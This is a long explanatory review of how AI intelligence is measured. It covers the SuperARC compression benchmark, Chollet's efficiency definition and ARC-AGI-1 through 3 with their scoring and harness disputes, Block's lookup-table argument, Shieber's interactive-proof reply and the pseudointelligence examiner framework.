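In the first task, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues asked three time-series forecasting models, Chronos, TimeGPT-1 and Lag-Llama, to predict the last digit of binary sequences. Some sequences were random and others were "climbers", strings that CTM ranks as simpler than some shorter strings. Lag-Llama got 70% of the climbers right, while the other two barely reached 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. On random sequences all three did about as well as guessing, which is the best any method can do. The models also had to predict between 10% and 75% of the terms in integer sequences, and accuracy fell as complexity rose.

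In the second task, free-form generation, general language models including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen and DeepSeek had to produce formulas or Python scripts for integer sequences at three levels of complexity. Accuracy fell sharply from the simplest level to the most complex, and the models relied more on well-known sequences such as the primes than on working out new rules. However, the most complex level consists of random-looking sequences, some of which may have no compact formula.

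For the third task, ChatGPT alone wrote code in seven programming languages, from Python to ArnoldC, a joke language made of Arnold Schwarzenegger's film lines. Most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand, but they asked only for code that produces the sequence, with no explanations, and most programmers would write a print statement for a short sequence.

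### The final score

The headline test uses 100 short binary sequences. A program checks whether each answer reproduces its sequence exactly, and correct answers fall into three types. For 0101010101, a print answer repeats the digits, an "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the ones (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), and a genuine formula gives a rule, such as "1 if n is even". The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

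where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of genuine formulas, ordinal answers and prints. Each δ is a compression factor between 0 and 1 for answers of that type. It comes from the ratio

(normalised BDM of the sequence) / (normalised BDM of the formula),

which a function called the hyperbolic tangent squeezes into that range. Normalising means placing an object between the simplest and the most complex objects of its own size.

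| System | Genuine formulas | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solver | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

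Of the 28 language models, 15 got every sequence wrong. Claude 3.5 found six genuine formulas, Llama 4 Scout found one, and the other models found none.

By the test's own measure, none of the models compressed the sequences better on average than copying does. A printed copy is as complex as the sequence, so its ratio is 1 and its compression factor, the hyperbolic tangent of that ratio, is 0.762. GPT-4o-mini's printed copies have this factor, and no model's answers of any type average above it. Claude 3.5's genuine formulas have a factor of only 0.449. Normalisation also allows a formula longer than its sequence to get a good ratio if its text is regular enough, which isn't compression in the usual sense.

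The ranking therefore comes from the weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100. Without them, GPT-4o-mini would score 0.762 and GPT-4.5 would score 0.419, which reverses their order. It is reasonable to value a rule above a copy, but the sizes of the weights are a choice and don't follow from the theory. Under the theory, copying is even the best answer for a random sequence, because no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. Some of the binary strings are random.

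### Why newer models score lower

GPT-4.5 scored 0.042, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 scored zero. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 scored 0.033, and the three later Claude models scored zero. Later Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models also scored lower than earlier ones. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around people.

The models' answers seem to differ more because of how each model interprets the request than because of ability. Of the 28 models, 22 gave the same type of answer to all 100 sequences: one always listed positions, six always printed, and 15 were always wrong. Differences in ability would normally produce a mixture, with the easier sequences right and the harder ones wrong.

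The prompts could easily have this effect. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues deliberately used the simplest prompt they could to avoid giving the models hints, although they acknowledge that prompting strongly affects how well models write code. Their description of the prompts doesn't suggest that the models were told a printed answer would score a hundredth as much as a formula.

It's also hard to believe that GPT-5.2 can't reproduce a short string of zeros and ones, a task GPT-4o-mini got right 100 times out of 100, when a version of GPT-5.2 had set a record on FrontierMath Tier 4. The newer models may have attempted real formulas and made mistakes, or written answers in a form that the checking program couldn't run. Reading the answers would settle this, and the authors have put their data online.

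SuperARC also reports that scores were stable across random samples of 25 to 100 sequences. But a model that always gives the same type of answer will have a stable score whichever sequences it gets. To find out whether the prompt affects the scores, testers would have to vary the prompt.

### The reference solver

The top row of the results lists "AIXI/BDM/CTM" with a perfect score of 1.000. No computer can run AIXI, so its score, at least, can't be a measurement. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that CTM and BDM "would achieve" perfect scores and excel "by design".

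The same two methods also rank the binary sequences by complexity and grade the compression of the answers, so the solver isn't independent of the test. The solver has a unique advantage on any string in the CTM table, because researchers built the table by running the programs that print those strings. Hernández-Orallo's C-test had a similar weakness.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reply that BDM is more than a lookup table because it assembles short programs into explanations of longer data. They concede that changing the block size can change how sequences rank and that BDM can miss patterns that cross block boundaries. But they say that the models fail mostly on short sequences, where BDM is most accurate, and that their conclusions depend on broad patterns rather than fine differences in complexity. They add that their reference solver searches for actual programs and doesn't rely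 on BDM estimates.

Their point about broad patterns is partly right. A program can check whether an answer is correct without using BDM, so the finding that these models seldom offered a rule for a binary string doesn't depend on the estimators. But finding rules for short strings by program search shows only that the search works on short strings, where it needs the least computation.

### From short strings to general ability

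The models did much better on the 90 integer sequences, producing more genuine formulas and scoring higher. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues left these out of the headline score because the models had probably memorised familiar sequences. This is a fair concern, but integer sequences may also be easier to describe with formulas than short binary strings are. Testing the models on new integer sequences, generated from simple rules and absent from any catalogue, would help separate the two explanations.

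Like Legg and Veness's AIQ, the test lacks evidence that its scores predict anything else. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues point to earlier work in which people's ability to produce random-looking sequences, as measured by CTM, peaked at age 25. They say researchers still need to test how well people can predict such sequences.

The scores also go out of date quickly. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* announced the test in April 2025, and the journal version of June 2026 includes models up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5. Newer systems already existed by then, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers. The free-form task mostly used models from 2024. The authors promise to keep an online table up to date.

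### Does progress need symbolic methods?

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that AI can progress further only by combining language models with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and programs. They support this with a proof that better prediction goes together with better compression by programs, rather than by statistics alone.

The proof concerns what a good predictor achieves and doesn't determine how one must be built. A neural network could in principle learn to compress in this way through ordinary training. The experiments can't settle the question either, because the only symbolic system they include is the reference solver. A direct test would give the same language model the same sequences with and without a program-search tool.

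There is some outside evidence that combining symbolic and neural methods helps. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a purely symbolic program for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the program scored 31.53%, which Case and Danger report was higher than either system scored alone. This supports the view that symbolic methods are useful, but the SuperARC paper makes the stronger claim that they are necessary.

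Their definition of "symbolic" also makes the claim hard to refute. They count document retrieval, agent workflows and long context windows as symbolic additions to language models, so almost any improvement would fit the claim. Zenil has changed his view somewhat, telling Nautilus that the deep-learning school, which holds that pattern matching and more data are enough, is "more right than I believed at the beginning". He also said that the systems now proving new mathematical results are no longer just language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools.

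## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC-AGI tests

SuperARC scores the rule that a model finds for a sequence. The AI researcher François Chollet had already used the same theory to score how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to go with this definition, and AI companies now quote scores on them when they release a model.

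Chollet observes that developers can make a program skilled at a known task by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. Such a program may beat every human at chess and still be unable to learn draughts. A measure of intelligence therefore has to account for how much knowledge and practice went into the skill.

A measure of intelligence also has to specify which tasks count. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but human bodies can't cope with most places in the universe. People quickly find a near-shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest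 known methods. Chollet's measure applies to a stated scope of tasks, and he recommends choosing tasks that matter to people.

### The terms of the definition

Chollet separates a learner from the programs it produces. For example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is a learner, and a trained network that plays one game is what he calls a skill program. The learner practises on training situations and gets feedback, and then its program is tested on new situations without further help. Skill is the program's expected score in those new situations.

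Chollet measures the other terms with Kolmogorov complexity, written H(S), and a relative version, H(S | X), which is the length of the shortest program that produces S given X as input. Let S be the shortest program that solves a task well enough, L₀ the learner before training, Lₜ the learner at step t, and Dₜ the data it receives at that step.

Priors are the share of the solution that the learner holds from the start:

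P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S).

Experience is the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step, added up over all steps:

E = Σ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, Dₜ)] / H(S).

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has the initial learner and R, the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training:

G = H(S | R, L₀) / H(S).

A task then contributes

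ω × θ × G / (P + E)

to the learner's intelligence, where θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value we place on reaching it. The full formula averages this over the tasks in the scope and over possible courses of training. Courses that don't lead to the required skill add nothing.

Suppose that the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, ω and θ are both 1, and two learners each start with 200 of the bits, so P is 0.2. The training material contains the other 800. The first learner absorbs everything at once, so E is 0.8. The second absorbs only half and has to go through the material again, receiving 800 new bits the first time and 400 the second, so E is 1.2. If G is 0.4, the first learner scores 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 and the second scores 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.29. A third learner, whose developers built in 900 of the bits, scores at most 0.1 because only 100 bits of the solution are left to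 find.

G is largest when the simplest rule that fits the training data is far from the solution, which may seem odd. In Chollet's example, a point on a line at −0.75 has the label False and one at 0.15 has the label True. The rule "x is greater than 0" fits both but fails when a new point at −0.1 turns out to be True. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the new point correctly. Chollet concludes that a program must be longer to be prepared for surprises, which conflicts with SuperARC's premise that understanding is compression. However, his example only shows that the shortest rule can be wrong, since the longer program would have failed if the new point had been False.

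Nobody can calculate these terms for real tasks, since H is uncomputable and the shortest solution is usually unknown. The terms also depend on the choice of reference machine. A change of 100 bits in each length could move P in the example from 0.2 to anywhere between 0 and 0.36. The same change can have a far larger effect on the weights in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, where length enters as an exponent instead of a ratio. The choice of reference machine matters less than the choice of scope and of the values ω, which Chollet calls subjective.

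Chollet offers his formula as a guide for building tests and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### What a puzzle holds constant

Chollet's way around the uncomputable terms was to design tests in which they vary little. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the output that goes with a new input. Here is a made-up miniature, with digits for colours and 0 for the background:

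```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
0 2 0     0 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 4     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     3 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     3 0 0     0 0 5     ? ? ?
```

In both examples, a coloured cell drops to the bottom row. In the test, another cell is already there. Most people would put the 4 in the middle row, on top of the 5, because they assume that solid objects don't pass through each other. That assumption is a prior, the two examples are the experience, and the generalization difficulty comes from the obstacle, which neither example contained.

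The ARC-AGI score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures only skill, but the test is designed to hold the other terms in Chollet's definition roughly constant. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and small numbers, and they avoid words and learned symbols. Every test-taker gets the same few examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official puzzles are secret. If these controls work, a system that solves more puzzles is also a more efficient learner.

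The ARC test works only if test-takers bring similar knowledge. Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. By that standard, language models should not have taken it, because they were trained on much of the web.

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, in 2024. The foundation believes that the puzzles were well represented in the training data of leading models, whether or not the developers intended this. As evidence, its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as bare digits, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same format, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them.

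ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30 for version 1. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24%. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In December Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%. Her system ran without internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Skill on these puzzles clearly rose a great deal, but nobody knows how much the systems' priors and experience rose too, so we can't tell from the scores how much more efficiently the systems learn.

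### Scoring by the number of moves

With ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the foundation made efficiency part of the score itself. It had written in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year, that it hoped this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

Each test is a small game on a 64×64 grid in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the contest. To keep the games distinct, the designers used a practical version of relative complexity, checking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

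The score compares the number of moves that an AI system and a person need on first contact with a game. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the designers ranked those who finished it by their number of moves and took the middle one, or the slower of the middle two, as the human baseline h. If the system needs a moves, its level score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow a maximum of 1.32, but the paper's text gives 115%. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's rule as written here. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose a system plays a game with five levels and fails the last.

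| Level | Human baseline | System's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not solved | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 5.05 / 15, or 33.7%, although the system finished four of the five levels. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so that speed on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones. Testers stop a system at five times the human number of moves, when completing the level would earn only 4%.

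The number of moves roughly approximates Chollet's E, which includes only information that is relevant and new to the learner. The score counts every move, even those back along a familiar corridor. It doesn't account for thinking time or priors.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. The human baseline for a level leaves out anyone who failed it. The scoring rule was stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a baseline set by the second-best person and a cap of 1.0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led at that point with 0.37%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the foundation's revised table of April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%.

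### The scores on version 3

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| by July | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

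These are scores on the semi-private games. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. In July, *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) had extended the trend and predicted that the test would saturate by the end of the year. With the provider's features, saturation took about two months.

The two columns differ in what a model can remember between moves. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model chose to write down. The second set-up, the Provider Adapter, uses general features of the company's own service to preserve the private reasoning and condense the older part of a long conversation (compaction).

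Astra's two famous scores come from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness, at maximum effort, and 99.9% with the adapter, at high effort. At maximum effort, the adapter score was 98.6%. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. On the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

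### Model or system?

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure and describes the test as saturated. OpenAI had already argued for this kind of set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with retained reasoning and compaction. It argues more generally that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical set-up around it.

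TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical. With reasoning off, Astra on the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points, so the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize keeps both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

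The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 7.8% without them. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title describes a tripling. OpenAI probably used the easier public games, on which Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give Sol's ordinary score as 13.33%, about a third of 38.3%. If so, the disputed claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5's 30.2% compared scores on two different sets of games.

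Still, the model matters as well as the harness. With much the same two features, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra nearly 100%. On the Standard harness, the gap between them was 55 points. Each score therefore measures a particular combination of model and harness.

According to The Decoder, Chollet considers a harness off limits if someone made it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark's format into it, but he considers general settings available to all customers fair. His formalism supports this distinction. It includes a function that updates the learner's state after every situation, so whatever a system remembers between moves is part of the system. A general memory feature contains almost no information about the games and adds almost nothing to P, while a harness with game strategies adds a lot. People who took the test could also remember what they had been thinking. By this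 reasoning, the adapter result is the better measure of what Astra can do, and the Standard result shows how well it does with only its notes.

Zeng and colleagues report that a harness built for the games scored 99% on the public set using Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, though they used Fable 5 to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Opus 5. Both results are self-reported, and neither shows much about how the harnesses would do on unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

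It also tested how well such harnesses transfer. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation took the first result as proof that the models could see the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that scores depend more on perception than on planning. If that is right, a low score may partly reflect trouble reading a grid as numbers, when people see it as a picture.

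### What the number of moves leaves out

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has passed human parity on this measure of efficiency. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from machines after machines could finish the games, but leading models tend either to miss a game's rules or to play it about as efficiently as people do. For the strongest models, then, counting moves may add little to counting completed levels.

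Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, and its best adapter run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's 2019 paper lists computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a definition of intelligence could include, but the score measures none of them.

The omission of priors is more serious. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder describes a check on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, in which Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. A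 player who knows the rules before moving has a high P and needs very little E, but the ARC-AGI-3 score would count this as efficient learning. The Witness results are consistent with training on games of this type, though they can't show what Anthropic trained on. The same doubt applies to Astra, which was released six months after the games.

The issue is clearer in the 2026 contest, because entrants could build systems specifically for these games. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on private games, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* gives the contest's limits as one graphics processor and nine hours. The system's designers deserve much of the credit for such a score, and Chollet's P would include their contribution.

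ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027, and Faisal says its tasks will require new ideas.

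## Pseudointelligence: capability judged relative to an examiner

Two players can get the same ARC-AGI-3 score even if one worked out a game's rules and the other already knew them, because the score depends only on their moves. Every black-box evaluation, in which testers can only give a system inputs and read its outputs, has some version of this problem. The philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine with a stored reply to everything anyone could type.

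### A table of every conversation

Block was criticising the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

A person can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagined programmers recording all the conversations of that length in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types sentence A, the machine looks up the recorded conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks among the conversations that start with A, B and C, and so on. The machine passes any test of up to an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking.

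By his rough estimate, the table would hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He didn't think this mattered, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

A lookup table of a benchmark's answers is small enough to build. A list of 500 fixes would give a perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, and several models could already reproduce some of those fixes. Testers therefore need to know when a test can rule out memorisation.

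### The Turing test as an interactive proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that Block's machine is logically possible but argued that tests of under a minute each are enough to rule it out in practice. He modeled the Turing test as an interactive proof, a method from complexity theory in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking random questions.

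In the standard example, a prover claims that two large graphs (sets of points joined by lines) are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The questioner secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and would get 20 answers right in a row about once in a million attempts.

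Shieber uses this as an analogy and not as a formal proof. Let's say a system has a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible conversations. The judge draws k conversations at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly in more than 75% of them. The chance that a system below the 50% mark passes is then less than

e^(−k/16).

The formula gives about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, about 1 in 140 million for 300, and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber's paper, however, gives 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300 conversations.

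The other half of the argument is about storage. A table needs only 100 entries to pass 100 tests if its builder knows the questions in advance. But the number of entries it needs to respond sensibly to half of all possible conversations doubles with each bit added to the conversation's length. Beyond some length, no physical object can hold the table.

Shieber estimated that length from the size of the universe. He assumed one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which nothing can be stored, which gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The universe has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁶⁴, a table the size of the universe can cover only roughly 670 bits of conversation. English carries about one bit per letter, or five per word, so 670 bits is about 140 words, which takes less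 than a minute to say.

The result hardly depends on the physics, because the longest conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be about 800 words, still less than a five-minute conversation. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also allows for the time that signals take to cross the table. A machine can't use an entry billions of light years away, which shortens the limit to about 27 seconds. For a table one mile in radius that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

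The argument rules out only a complete table. Block had already suggested a hybrid machine that combines a limited table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chat program, which turned a user's words back into questions. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) would exclude such hybrids from the debate by requiring that the table be exhaustive and not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. That rule is fair for Block's thought experiment, but a language model that has memorised a lot and generalises a little is much closer to the hybrid. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, and leaves open whether some other objection to the Turing test succeeds.

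The error bound also assumes that the judge draws conversations at random from all possible ones. If the judge asks only common questions, a table of practical size could hold the answers. Shieber adds that an interactive proof convinces only the person who picked the questions. Someone who watches a demonstration can't tell whether the presenter kept to topics that the system handles well, and neither can outsiders when developers choose and run their own tests.

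### Randomness depends on the observer

Block and Shieber assumed that we can recognise a sensible reply. Real judges vary, and Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to his program in private. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, therefore made the judge part of the definition. They borrowed the idea from pseudorandomness, the theory of sequences that look random but are not.

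In their example, Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls it. If Obi has only his eyes, the toss is effectively random to him. If he has sensors that measure how the coin leaves her hand and a computer that works out the landing in a millisecond, he can call it correctly almost every time. The coin behaves identically in both cases, so whether the toss counts as random depends on what the observer can measure and compute.

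Formally, let D be a class of observers, each of which looks at a sample and accepts or rejects it. A distribution P is ε-pseudorandom against D if, for every observer d in D,

|Pr[d accepts a sample from P] − Pr[d accepts a truly random sample]| < ε.

Suppose a device tosses two fair coins, writes the results as bits, and adds a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two bits are perfectly random, so for an observer who reads only two, the difference is 0. An observer who reads all three can check whether the number of ones is even. It always is for the device, but only half the time for three truly random bits, so the difference is 0.5.

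### An examiner who can't tell the difference

Murty and colleagues replaced the truly random source with an ideal performer. They define a capability as a probability distribution μ over pairs of questions and acceptable answers. For addition, a sample from μ might be two random three-digit numbers paired with their sum. A model g has the capability relative to a given examiner if that examiner can't distinguish the model's answers from those of μ.

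The examiner e is an algorithm that asks questions for r rounds. It can choose each question in light of the earlier answers, and at the end it accepts or rejects. Its distinguishing advantage is

dist_e(g, μ) = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|.

Suppose a model adds three-digit numbers correctly except when the answer ends in 7, which happens for one sum in ten. An examiner who asks one random sum and accepts a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1. If the examiner asks 20 random sums and accepts only if every answer is correct, the model passes 12% of the time and the advantage is 0.88. An examiner who has spotted the pattern can get an advantage of 1 with one question, by asking a sum whose answer ends in 7.

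Like Chollet, Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as the ability to learn many capabilities and not as any one of them. Their full definition therefore compares two learners, one that produces models and one that produces examiners. For each capability μ in a class M, the model learner gets m example pairs drawn from μ, and the examiner learner gets n different ones. The model learner is pseudointelligent with respect to the examiner learner and M if, for every μ in M and all ε and δ between 0 and 1,

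Pr[dist_e(g, μ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The budgets m, n and r may all grow as ε and δ shrink. If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the examiner's acceptance rates for the model and the ideal must differ by no more than five percentage points in at least 99% of training runs.

Pseudointelligence is modeled on pseudorandomness but is weaker in one respect. It has to hold only against the examiners that one particular learning procedure produces, whereas pseudorandomness has to hold against every observer in a class. If the procedure always produces an examiner who accepts everyone, the advantage is always zero and every learner is pseudointelligent. The definition provides a way to state a claim about capability, but a reader still has to judge whether the examiner was any good.

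It also rewards imitation, even of mistakes. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a model can fail by doing better than the ideal. If μ consists of answers by human doctors, who sometimes make mistakes, a model that never makes any can be told apart from them and fails. Block had raised a similar worry about judges who reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style.

### Naming, funding and separating the examiner

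Murty and colleagues conclude from the framework that anyone who claims a model is intelligent should name the examiner and the capabilities in question. "The model can add" is incomplete in the same way as "the toss was random". The claim becomes definite once we add that a test of 20 random sums found no errors.

They also argue that spending on examiners should grow with spending on models. They list several resources to compare:

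- the number of examples that each learner gets
- the range of models and examiners that the learners can produce
- the computation that goes into training each side
- the computation that the model needs for an answer, and that the examiner needs to choose a question and reach a verdict

A model might still fool an examiner that uses as much computation as it does. In cryptography, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, a fast generator has to fool observers that may use far more time than it takes to run once. It is unknown whether ordinary training can produce models that similarly fool examiners using much more computation than they do, and nothing in the framework excludes it.

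They also conclude that a model can't certify itself. Suppose the model that gets sums ending in 7 wrong also acts as examiner, and accepts an answer if it would have given the same one. It then passes itself every time. In principle the fault still shows under the definition, because this examiner would reject the ideal performer's correct answers 10% of the time. But testers rarely put the ideal performer through their own test, so they see only the perfect score. The framework allows self-examination only when the examiner's copy learns from independent examples. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, similarly advise against using a judge from the same model family as the system being tested, because such judges tend to favour that family's output.

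### Static and adversarial tests

In this framework, a static benchmark is a simple examiner that stores n examples in a lookup table, picks one at random, and accepts the model if its answer matches the stored one. An examiner that stores only five sums has a 59% chance of having none that end in 7, in which case it would never detect a fault confined to such sums, however many rounds it ran. Models can also pass by learning a shortcut that happens to give the right answers to the stored questions.

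In an adversarial test, the examiner uses a second model to find hard questions, keeping only those it gets wrong. Human writers may also rewrite questions until the second model fails. If the second model fails only on sums ending in 7, filtering 1,000 random sums through it would leave about 100, all ending in 7. A model with the same fault would fail all of them, while a model that fails only on sums ending in 3 would get them all right. An adversarial test is therefore limited by its second model and its initial examples, which Murty and colleagues identify as its main resources. They also describe a related kind of test, in which a model writes the questions without targeting another model's mistakes.

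### Bounds on what an examiner can establish

The framework would become a measuring tool if we could calculate, for example, how many examples n an examiner needs to fairly test a model trained on m examples. Murty and colleagues left such bounds to future work, and how n compares with m still seems to be an open question. The next section covers theorems on how many questions a tester has to ask. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved limits on which differences an examiner can perceive, not on how many examples it needs.

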